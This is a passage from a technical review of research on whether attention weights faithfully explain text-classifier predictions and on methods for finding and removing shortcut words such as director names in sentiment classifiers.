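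They then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. In one negative film review, the original attention fell largely on "waste", in "what a waste of time". The alternative weights highlighted "was" instead, and the probability of "positive" stayed at 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In every dataset, they found many texts for which very different weights gave essentially the same output.

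Such weights are easy to construct for the Spielberg sentence. With 0.27 on "terrible", 0.73 on "film" and nothing on the other words, the probability of "positive" is still about 0.26. The heat map now makes it look as if the classifier based its decision on a topic word with no polarity. This is possible because the five weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the right total. A longer text leaves even more freedom in choosing the weights.

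The diabetes dataset was an exception. When a classifier predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes, changing its attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are decisive, so the prediction changes if attention moves away from them. Film reviewers more often express their opinion several times, which would explain why attention can change without much effect on the prediction.

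Shuffling can also have little effect simply because the weights are nearly equal to begin with, as in classifiers with a large scaling factor.

The alternative weights show that the classifier could have reached the same output with a different distribution of attention, but Jain and Wallace note that its attention layer might never produce that distribution.

### Erasing the most attended items

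Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words of the original text. Their classifiers assigned star ratings to Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews (with ten classes for IMDB) and topics to questions from Yahoo Answers. They erased an input by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights.

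In their first test, they compared erasing the item with the highest weight to erasing a random one. They report the most detailed results for the Hierarchical Attention Network, whose final attention layer weights whole sentences. Erasing the top sentence nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two sentences usually had similar weights. By this measure, attention contains information about importance.

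However, erasing the sentence with the most attention changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. This is a low rate for the sentence that supposedly matters most, since many of the texts have ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the class, so the prediction can stay the same without the top sentence even if that sentence is important.

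Their second test therefore erased items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared four rankings:

- a random order;
- the attention weights;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

In classifiers with an encoder, ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than the random order, but often far more than the two rankings that use gradients. In each of these 16 classifiers, the gradient alone took fewer erasures than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it took more. In ten of them, it took fewer on more than half of all texts.

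The worked example suggests why. For a negative verdict, the gradient with respect to a word's attention weight is proportional to minus the word's polarity score. Ranking by gradient therefore puts words that support the verdict first and words that oppose it last, whereas ranking by attention mixes the two. Suppose "Spielberg" had an attention score of 2.1, above the 2.0 of "terrible". The verdict would still be negative, but erasing words in order of attention would remove "Spielberg" first, making the verdict more negative, and then "terrible", leaving a total of zero. Erasing them in order of gradient would remove "terrible" first, which would flip the verdict.

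Attention performs poorly partly because of how importance is defined. Serrano and Smith note that an item could instead count as important if it pushes the prediction towards any class. By that definition, ranking "Spielberg" highly would be correct.

For all four rankings, the number of words that had to be erased to change the prediction depended heavily on the encoder. In classifiers with a single attention layer over all the words and a recurrent encoder, the prediction often changed only after most of the words were erased. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, the prediction changed much earlier. With no encoder, it changed earlier still, and ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. In that setting, even the least efficient ranking required erasing more than half the words in only 12.4% of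 Amazon reviews.

The convolutional version may be a reasonable compromise, since it gave up little accuracy (in per cent):

| Encoder below a single attention layer | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 49.1 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| Convolutional | 48.2 | 54.4 | 60.7 |
| None | 45.4 | 50.2 | 58.2 |

These results make sense if a recurrent encoder copies the evidence to many positions, so that erasing one of them removes little.

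### The reply: four more tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. An attention layer computes the weights for every text with the same parameters, which it learned together with the rest of the classifier. In the simple classifier, if "film" had a high attention score in the Spielberg sentence, it would have the same score in every other review that contains the word. Alternative weights found separately for each text ignore this constraint.

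They also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, and that finding a second does not make the first false. This is persuasive if an explanation only has to be plausible, but if it has to be faithful, being able to choose a different heat map remains a problem, as they acknowledge.

Their first test was to train the same recurrent classifier with equal weights throughout. If it does as well without learned attention, they argue, there is little point in interpreting the attention. Another test transferred attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and so has no access to context. The F1 scores for both tests were:

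| Model | Attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | Equal | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| No context | Equal | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| No context | Learned by this model | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| No context | From the recurrent classifier | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| No context | From an adversarial classifier | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST, learned attention improved the recurrent classifier by only 0.009, which could easily be due to chance on a test set of 1,725 texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter call SST a borderline case and keep it, but they drop two topic datasets on which attention made similarly little difference. On IMDB, the gain was 0.023, which is small but more likely to be real.

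The simpler model performed better with the transferred weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. On IMDB, it performed as well with them as the full recurrent classifier. This is good evidence that attention on long reviews highlights words that are informative even out of context. On SST, all the scores except the last are too close together to support a strong conclusion.

The transfer test warrants caution for two reasons. First, the recurrent classifier processed the whole text before assigning the weights, so the weights can contain information about the context. For instance, if "good" gets a low weight after "not", the simpler model benefits from a negation it cannot detect. Second, a director's name that predicts the label would help the simpler model just as "superb" would.

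To measure how much attention varies between training runs, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more copies of the recurrent classifier from different random starts. On SST, the copies distributed their attention much like the original. For hospital records without diabetes, the copies' attention already differed considerably, which makes the alternative weights for these records less remarkable. Attention was stable on SST even though the classifier barely needs it there, so a heat map can be reproducible without having much influence on accuracy.

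The last test was a fairer version of the search for alternative weights. Instead of altering each text separately, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new classifier, the adversary. Its loss penalised any difference from the original's predictions and rewarded differences from the original's attention. The results depended on the size of the reward:

| Reward for different attention | SST: F1 | SST: change in prediction | SST: distance in attention | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: change in prediction | IMDB: distance in attention |
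|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.01 | 0.821 | 0.036 | 0.624 | 0.885 | 0.039 | 0.691 |

The change in prediction is the average difference in probability from the original classifier, and the distance in attention is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. On SST, attention could change almost completely while the average change in prediction rose only from 0.032 to 0.038. On IMDB, the change in prediction doubled but was still only 0.022, and the F1 score hardly changed.

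Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the original search exaggerated how easily attention can change, because a single set of parameters cannot reach the same extremes on every text. They are right, but much of the objection still holds, because their own results show that two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions on IMDB with very different heat maps.

Their main counterargument rests on the last row of the transfer table. The model without context did far worse with weights from the adversary with a reward of 0.001 than with equal weights. The adversary did well with the same weights, presumably because its recurrent encoder learned to carry information to the positions it attended to. If so, its heat map highlights words that are uninformative in themselves, even though the vectors at those positions are informative.

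On sentiment data, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. SST reviews are so short that a classifier can do without learned attention. A heat map of an SST classifier is therefore little evidence of what the classifier needed. On IMDB, ordinary training finds useful words, and attention on them is some evidence of what predicts the label. It is weaker evidence that a particular classifier relied on those words, because its encoder may have moved the information elsewhere. None of these tests examined shortcut words separately.

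### The missing sign

Most of these measures ignore whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) propose a check for this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They remove the word with the largest weight in an explanation and see whether the model becomes less confident in its prediction. If the weight is positive but confidence rises, the explanation has the wrong sign, and they count a violation.

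The original Spielberg sentence passes, because "terrible" has the largest weight and removing it lowers the confidence in "negative". The version in which "Spielberg" has a slightly higher score than "terrible" fails, because removing the name raises the confidence in "negative" from 0.57 to 0.94.

Liu and colleagues ran the test with recurrent and convolutional classifiers and averaged over three ways of removing a word: cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, or replacing it with a mask. They also tried multiplying the attention weights by gradients, or by only the sign or only the size of the gradients. The shares of texts with a violation were:

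| Explanation | Yelp ratings | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In nearly a third of the Yelp reviews, the word with the most attention counted against the predicted rating. One review praises "good service" but complains of "horrible garbage", and the classifier labels it negative. The attention weights alone make both phrases look like reasons for that label.

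Liu and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to attention weights having no sign. But the size of the gradient has no sign either, and it reduced violations as much as the sign did on Yelp and more on the news topics. The violations therefore often seem to occur because the most attended word has little influence, so removing it may shift the prediction slightly in either direction.

The near-perfect score for attention times gradient is to be expected in a test based on erasure. In the simple classifier, this product is proportional to a word's weight times its polarity, which is close to what erasure measures. The method did less well on transformers, and on both SST and Yelp, violations generally became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers.

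### Formulas for the difference

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) works out the exact relationship between attention, gradients and erasure for a transformer with a single layer, several attention heads and a linear output. The classification token attends to all the words, and the output is the average over the heads.

With one head, their formula for the gradient carries over directly to the simple classifier. For the total s, the gradient with respect to the vector of word j is

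αⱼ [ w + (sⱼ − s) v / λ ]

The first term arises because changing the word's vector changes its polarity score. The second arises because it also changes the word's attention score, and with it the weights of all the words. More attention on a word raises the total only if the word's polarity score sⱼ is above the current total s. Both terms contain the attention weight αⱼ as a factor, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate at all. But the gradient also depends on the classifier's vector w, which attention weights do not include.

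The gradient is a list of numbers, and researchers turn it into a single value per word in different ways. Some take its length, which is never negative and so has the same problem with signs as attention. Another option, gradient times input, takes the dot product with the word's vector. This gives

αⱼ [ sⱼ + (sⱼ − s) aⱼ ]

Lopardo and colleagues also analyse LIME, a widely used method based on erasure. LIME creates many copies of a text with random words replaced by a placeholder, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. For a long text without repeated words, they prove that the coefficient of a word is approximately

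3/2 × (weight × polarity of the word − weight × polarity of the placeholder)

If the placeholder has no polarity, LIME therefore recovers weight times polarity, apart from a constant factor. A five-word sentence is too short for the approximation to be reliable, but it illustrates the difference:

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient × input | LIME, by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.30 | +2.70 | +1.34 |
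| film | 0.08 | +0.02 | 0 |
| terrible | 0.49 | −4.83 | −2.94 |

Both methods show that the name and the evaluative word move the prediction in opposite directions, and that "film" contributes almost nothing. If attention on "film" rose because of a quirk of training, LIME would still give it a coefficient of zero. Lopardo and colleagues see this as a clear advantage, since the output layer can cancel a word's influence however much attention it gets.

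They also apply the methods to a real review. All the methods rated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Attention gave its highest value to "popular", which no other method ranked first.

These formulas settle the matter only for one layer without the additional non-linear steps of a full transformer.

### The case for gradient methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a developer who wants a faithful account of which words mattered for a model's prediction has no good reason to use attention. They point out that gradient attribution and related methods were designed for this purpose. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe only one step in the middle.

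Convenience is not a strong reason to use attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could simply use the gradients. Models can even be trained to display misleading attention weights.

The case against attention weights is strong for classifiers with a recurrent encoder or a deep transformer, and Serrano and Smith's experiments support it. It is weaker for classifiers without an encoder, where attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, though the product of the two often ranked them better than either alone.

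A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word, not how much the word contributed, and it can be close to zero when the model is very confident. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients over small steps from a neutral input, such as vectors of zeros, to the real text, but the result depends on the choice of neutral input.

Gradient times input can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose we shift all the word vectors so that every attention score rises by 1 and every polarity score stays the same. The softmax gives the same attention weights as before, so no prediction changes. But gradient times input for "Spielberg" rises from 2.70 to 3.91.

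Erasure has a different weakness, which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. A text with missing words, such as "The film was", may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is strange and not because the erased word was important. They also concede that separate scores for each word cannot fully explain a complex model, since words can act in combination.

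Findings about SST may not carry over to tasks that depend more on attention. Bastings and Filippova mention that random attention weights hardly affect text classifiers, whereas equal weights make translation much worse. The SST findings are still relevant to anyone who wants to interpret a sentiment classifier.

Replacing attention with a faithful attribution method would only partly help with shortcut words. The method would show that "Spielberg" pushes the prediction towards "positive", which an attention heat map cannot show, but a developer would still have to notice that a name should not count as praise. In a favourable review, the sign of the attribution would not distinguish the name from "wonderful", because both would push towards "positive".

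### Recent work

Some newer studies of text classifiers leave attention out of the comparison. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) avoided attention weights, citing doubts about whether the weights reflect importance. They instead trained a small network to predict the word scores that LIME and a similar method, SHAP, would give, without erasing words from each new text. They tested it on BERT classifiers for sentiment, fake news and depression. Removing the words that PLEX rated highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing those chosen by LIME or SHAP.

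Other researchers still use attention but check it by erasure. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case and offers its attention over sentences as a partial explanation. To support this explanation, the researchers removed the sentences with the most attention and examined how the predictions changed. The earlier experiments show that this check is most informative when compared with removing random sentences and sentences chosen by other rankings.

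Attention weights can also fail to distinguish success from failure in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a model instructed not to use a certain word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, its average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 whether it obeyed or not. Its attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. Attention was almost the same in both cases, so it could not explain the difference in behaviour.

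The reliability of attention may vary even within a single model. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, examined a detector of fake speech that attends to 13 layers of a speech model. Won removed the layers from the attention path one at a time and measured how much the detector's errors increased. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention generally increased errors more, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which with only 13 layers is compatible with no relationship. The pattern of attention barely changed when Won recomputed it on resampled data (a correlation of 0.99), so its stability did not indicate where attention was reliable.

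## Cross-domain tests: topical words that predict the label by accident

An erasure test can show that "Spielberg" pushes a classifier towards the positive label, but not whether the name should have that influence. Reviews from another domain, or subject area, can help settle this. "Terrible" expresses disapproval of films, restaurants and toasters, while a director's name helps predict the label only for films. Wang and colleagues use this difference to search for shortcut words automatically. They rank words by attention, compare the ranking with one from a second domain, and then replace the remaining candidates with synonyms.

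### Ranking words by attention

Wang and colleagues start from the attention weights of the classification token in a BERT classifier. As described earlier, they add a sign, so all the weights in a text are negative if the predicted label is negative. For a word t that occurs cₜ times in the corpus, they average these signed weights over all its occurrences to get āₜ. They then divide by the sum of the averages for the whole vocabulary:

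Iₜ = āₜ / Σᵤ āᵤ

The final importance score is

Îₜ = log Iₜ − λ / log(1 + cₜ)

The last term lowers the scores of rare words, whose averages can be high by chance. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs three times loses 2.9 and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.6. The rare word therefore needs about ten times as much average attention to reach the same score. The top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56%, although Wang and colleagues call their method "not very sensitive" to λ.

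The logarithm causes a problem that the paper does not discuss. A word that occurs mainly in texts classified as negative has a negative average. If the averages for the whole vocabulary add up to a positive number, the word's share is negative too, and a negative number has no logarithm. This may be why the paper's lists of top-ranked words include hardly any negative ones. The lists include "terrific", "impeccable" and "heartfelt" for SST-2, "Awesome" and "Excellent" for Yelp, and "utensils", "thermometer" and the brand name "Cuisinart" for Amazon kitchen reviews. The ranking would probably miss "New York Subway", one of the paper's own examples of a shortcut, because the classifier associates it with the negative label.

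### Comparing two domains

A high rank can mean that a word is evaluative or that it is a shortcut. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues apply the same classifier to texts from two domains. They rescale each set of scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and subtract one from the other. With invented scores, the result could look like this:

| Word | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Difference |
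|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| terrific | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| delicious | 0.15 | 0.92 | −0.77 |

The cross-domain test flags "Spielberg" as a possible accidental predictor in film reviews, but not "terrific", which is important in both domains. However, its strongest candidate in restaurant reviews is "delicious", even though that word is praise. Wang and colleagues mention "ambitious" as a similar case in film reviews.

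The cross-domain tests compared SST-2 with Yelp, and Amazon kitchen reviews with Amazon electronics reviews. The classifier for the first pair was trained only on SST-2, without any Yelp labels, so it could not have learned that "burgers" and "patio", which the search flags as shortcuts for Yelp, accompany good ratings there. The Yelp list shows which restaurant words a classifier trained on film reviews attends to.

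The choice of second domain also matters. Kitchen and electronics reviews come from the same shop, so a word like "Arrived" could be a shortcut in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) criticise the method because it works only if at least one of the collections is free of the shortcut.

### Replacing suspects with synonyms

The last step is meant to remove words like "delicious" from the list of suspected shortcuts. Wang and colleagues replace each suspected word with synonyms in every text that contains it, then compare the classifier's accuracy before and after. If the word is genuine praise, a synonym such as "tasty" should make little difference. They keep a word on the list only if accuracy changes by more than a set amount.

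In one kitchen review, a customer complains that a container let bread go stale. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. In a favourable review of a remote control, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changed it from positive to negative. Neither word should affect the prediction, so the classifier is unreliable on these reviews, but it is less clear that the original words were shortcuts. The odd wording may have changed the prediction in the kitchen review, since "Keep loaf I made fresh" is ungrammatical and the edited text still contains "bread" later.

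A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also pass the test. If it has learned to associate both "film" and "movie" with complaints, swapping one for the other will not change its predictions.

### How many of the words were shortcuts

Wang and colleagues showed each word to three paid annotators, together with sample sentences, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. If the annotators answered no, the word counted as a shortcut. Among the 50 highest-ranked words, the shares of shortcuts were:

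| Ranking | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| After comparing domains | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| After replacing synonyms as well | 32% | 56% | 100% |

The first row is the most informative about attention itself: only one of the 50 highest-scoring words on SST-2 was a shortcut, compared with 39 on kitchen reviews. The same way of reading attention thus picks out mostly evaluative words in film reviews and mostly product words in kitchen reviews. Checking heat maps only on film reviews would not reveal this difference.

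The contributions of the two later steps also varied by dataset. For kitchen reviews, comparing domains was enough to remove every evaluative word from the top 50. On SST-2, comparing domains raised the number of shortcuts only from one to two, and replacing synonyms then raised it to 16.

These shares probably overstate the number of true shortcuts, because the annotators did not judge whether a word predicts the label. "Utensil" counts as a shortcut if it does not determine the sentiment, even if it is equally common in good and bad reviews. Some judgements are also debatable, such as counting "recycled" among the confirmed shortcuts for SST-2, because the word is usually a complaint when it describes a film. "Spielberg" is not among the top shortcuts that Wang and colleagues list.

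Wang and colleagues also tested the method against a list of known shortcut words. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using a dataset that earlier researchers had altered so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. Those researchers had also listed words that the classifier should ignore, such as "she" and "mr.", and 12 of these occurred in the evaluation data. The method ranked six of the 12 among its top ten words and nine among its top 50. Attention can therefore help find shortcuts that are strong and frequent.

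### Is attention at fault?

High attention on a shortcut could mean that attention is misleading, or that the classifier uses the word. Wang and colleagues repeated the search with integrated gradients, another explanation method. After all three steps, 34% of the top 50 words on SST-2 were shortcuts with integrated gradients, compared with 32% with attention. On Yelp, the figures were 60% and 56%. Attention and gradients agreed only weakly in recurrent classifiers, so these similar results suggest that the problem lies more in what the classifier learned than in how attention displays it. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) also warns that integrated gradients inherit biases from the trained model, though it does not measure this for sentiment.

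The comparison is only moderately strong evidence because both rankings went through the same two filters, which could make different lists look alike. Wang and colleagues did not report how many words the lists shared and did not repeat the test on kitchen reviews, where attention had picked out the most product words.

Better evidence comes from a classifier without attention. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a logistic regression on short film-review texts. This type of classifier gives each word one fixed coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words in a text. "Spielberg" and "animated" received large positive coefficients. "Seagal", the surname of an action-film actor, received a more negative coefficient than "failure". Because the model has no attention, these shortcuts must come from the training data.

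### How a shortcut word moves towards evaluative words

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied how training changes the vectors of such words in RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They fed the model one word at a time, averaged the output of its last layer, and looked for the words with the most similar vectors. About 92% of the SST-2 training texts containing "spielberg" were positive. Before training on SST-2, the name's nearest neighbours were similar-looking words and names, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg". After training, they included "exquisite", "lasting" and "remarkable".

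They also created shortcuts on purpose to study the effect under controlled conditions. They filtered a collection of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. Before training, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". After training, its neighbours included "flawed" and "disappointing", and "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

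Chew and colleagues measure this drift with a spurious score. They take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training and use a reference classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, to rate how positive each neighbour is. The score is the average change in positivity between the two lists. For "movie", it was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film" scored only 0.03 in both cases. The classifier trained on filtered reviews had learned to treat "movie", but not "film", as a sign of a negative review, so replacing "movie" with "film" would have exposed the shortcut.

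Chew and colleagues' finding suggests why attention has trouble separating label-relevant words from topic words, although they did not measure attention. A transformer computes attention weights from word vectors, so if training gives "spielberg" a vector similar to that of "exquisite", attention heads have little information to distinguish the two.

The drift can also reveal shortcuts without a second domain. Chew and colleagues scored every word in the vocabulary after ordinary training on SST-2, using the trained classifier as the reference. Human annotators judged 53% of the top 50 words to be shortcuts, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different classifiers and asked different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Chew and colleagues asked whether a word was causally related to the label. The confirmed shortcuts included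 "not", which can reverse an opinion although it doesn't express one.

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, rank suspect words without using a trained model. Their score is high for rare words that are strongly associated with one label, such as the name of the director Christopher Nolan. They penalise frequent words so that common sentiment words like "good" and "bad" rank low, but a rare evaluative word like "exquisite" could still rank high. Wang and colleagues instead penalise rare words to avoid chance results, so their method could overlook a name that occurs only a few times.

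### Matching similar sentences

Instead of changing domains or inventing new sentences, Wang and Culotta look for natural comparisons within one collection. For each sentence s that contains a given word, they take up to five words on either side and use BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence s* without the word. The labels y are +1 and −1, and the estimated effect of the word is

τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

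where N is the number of sentences containing the word. In one pair, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one. This pair contributes 2, which is evidence that "refreshing" matters. In another, "under the direction of spielberg" matches "under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair contributes 0.

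The method depends on finding good matches, and a small collection may not contain any. Some words with very similar estimated effects had matches of very different quality. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to classify words as genuine or spurious, using the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and several related measures. In the version for film reviews, similarity mattered more than the estimated effect.

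People labelled a few hundred words for training this classifier, and 96% of the time two annotators agreed. It had to sort words that all had a strong association with a label. The table gives the AUC for ranking spurious words above genuine ones:

| Words to classify | Trained on the same domain | Trained on the other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |

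A classifier trained on words from book reviews correctly gave "spielberg", "russian" and "cinema" high probabilities of being spurious in film reviews, and "refreshing" and "wonderful" lower ones. The signs that a word is spurious therefore seem to carry over between domains even when the spurious words themselves do not. At these AUC values, though, the classifier rates the genuine word as more likely to be spurious in a quarter to a third of pairs of one genuine and one spurious word.

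### What removing shortcuts does to accuracy

If a classifier relies on shortcuts that fail in other domains, removing them should help it there. Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts that the annotators had confirmed, retrained the classifier and tested it on other domains:

| Training and test domain | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy with masking in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to SST-2 | 71.5% | 72.8% |
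| Electronics to SST-2 | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| SST-2 to kitchen | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| SST-2 to electronics | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen to electronics | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Electronics to kitchen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The largest gain is 1.4 percentage points before rounding. The SST-2 accuracies are consistent with a test set of 872 texts, the size of the collection's development set, so this gain would amount to 12 texts and could partly be chance. Masking the words only during testing made almost no difference, which makes sense because film reviews rarely contain words like "Cuisinart". Any benefit must come from masking during training, which removes the brand names and makes the classifier rely more on evaluative words.

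On kitchen reviews that contained the shortcuts, retraining corrected some of the original errors, but accuracy stayed at 99.15%, so the retrained classifier must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

Wang and Culotta explain why an overall accuracy figure can hide the effect. They divided test sentences into those where a shortcut misleads the classifier, such as a negative sentence containing "spielberg", and those where it helps. As they removed more spurious words, performance on the misleading sentences improved by up to 20% for films and 30% for Kindle books. Performance fell by about 20% on the sentences where shortcuts had helped, and because there were more of these, overall performance gradually declined. Shortcuts therefore improve overall performance as long as the test data resemble the training data, so ordinary training does not discourage them.

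The damage is easier to see when a shortcut is extreme. Chew and colleagues trained a classifier on the filtered Amazon reviews, and it was 95.7% accurate on test reviews with the same bias. Its accuracy was 53.3%, little better than guessing, on unfiltered reviews that contained "book" or "movie". They prevented most of this drop by adding a penalty for changing the model's parameters during training, which kept the words close to their original meaning. Accuracy was then 95.3% on the biased reviews and 91.3% on the unfiltered ones.

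### Reviews that people edited

Another way to weaken a shortcut is to train the classifier on nearly identical texts with opposite labels. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to change texts just enough to reverse their labels. An editor might turn "The Spielberg film was terrible" into "The Spielberg film was superb". "Spielberg" now occurs once under each label, so its label purity in the pair is zero, and training on both versions provides no evidence for associating the name with either label.

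They applied the method to film reviews and to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the inference task, a classifier trained on 8,300 original sentence pairs was 77.8% accurate on original test pairs but 55.4% accurate on edited ones. A classifier trained on the same number of pairs, some of them edited, was 73.5% accurate on original test pairs and 67.1% accurate on edited ones. Like removing spurious words, training on edited pairs made the classifier more robust but slightly less accurate on ordinary data.

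In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) examined another set of film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Single words correlated with labels about as strongly in the edited reviews as in the originals. Combining the two sets can still remove a correlation, because editing can reverse its sign. Suppose a director's name occurs in nine positive reviews and one negative one. If the editors reverse every label but keep the name, it occurs in one positive and nine negative edited reviews. In the combined set it occurs in ten of each, so it no longer correlates with the label.

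Incomplete edits cause a different problem, which *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses mathematically. If a review calls a film both "terrible" and "dull", an editor might replace only the first word. "Dull" then appears under both labels, so the classifier may learn to ignore it even though it is evaluative. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) instead used a language model to make larger, freer edits. Training on the resulting reviews improved sentiment classification within and across domains, in some settings more than training on manual edits did.

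### Is "amazing" a shortcut too?

All these methods assume that some correlations between words and labels are legitimate. Gardner and colleagues reject this assumption for language understanding. "Amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by this word alone. Gardner and colleagues conclude that no single word should correlate with the label in a proper test of understanding, so half of the texts that contain "amazing" should be positive.

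They explain the imbalance in real data with a simple model. Imagine that someone collects reviews from a perfectly balanced source but rejects a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the share is two thirds and the label purity is one third. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not reduce the imbalance. It only makes it easier to detect, as their test statistic for a word with n occurrences shows:

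z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

For the film reviews of Lu and colleagues, this gives z = 6.0 for "powerful" and z = 6.9 for "best". The evidence of a correlation is stronger for "best", even though its label purity is lower, because it occurs in more texts.

The objection is persuasive for a test of language understanding but, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, much weaker for someone who only wants accurate classifications. It also gives no basis for saying that relying on "Spielberg" is worse than relying on "amazing".

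Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to distinguish topic words from label-relevant ones. Suppose "amazing" correlates with positive reviews, and so does "pizza", because these reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also does not change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

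Eisenstein makes this precise with a small artificial grammar, in which half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the topic goes with the sentiment. Pizza appears in a positive sentence with probability (1 + α)/4 and in a negative one with probability (1 − α)/4, so the label purity of "pizza" is the absolute value of α. If we balance the data so that α is zero, "pizza" stops predicting the label, but "delicious" usually still predicts it. α can easily differ in another domain, whereas the meaning of "delicious" rarely does. This is the best reason to compare domains the way Wang and colleagues do.

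In this grammar, a word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If exactly half of the sentences with each label contain a negation, neither "delicious" nor "isn't" predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that word counts cannot identify spurious correlations without some knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into two questions about a word:

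- Necessity: if we replace the word with another that fits the context, how likely is the label to change?
- Sufficiency: if we add the word to a text with the opposite label, how likely is the label to switch?

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a good classifier should ignore it. "Not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a classifier should use it together with other words. By this standard, the "not" in Chew and colleagues' list does not belong with the names. Joshi and colleagues admit that context can modify the effect of almost any word, which would make every word spurious under a strict definition. They therefore treat spuriousness as a matter of degree, so that "amazing", which is usually close to sufficient, counts as less spurious than a director's name.

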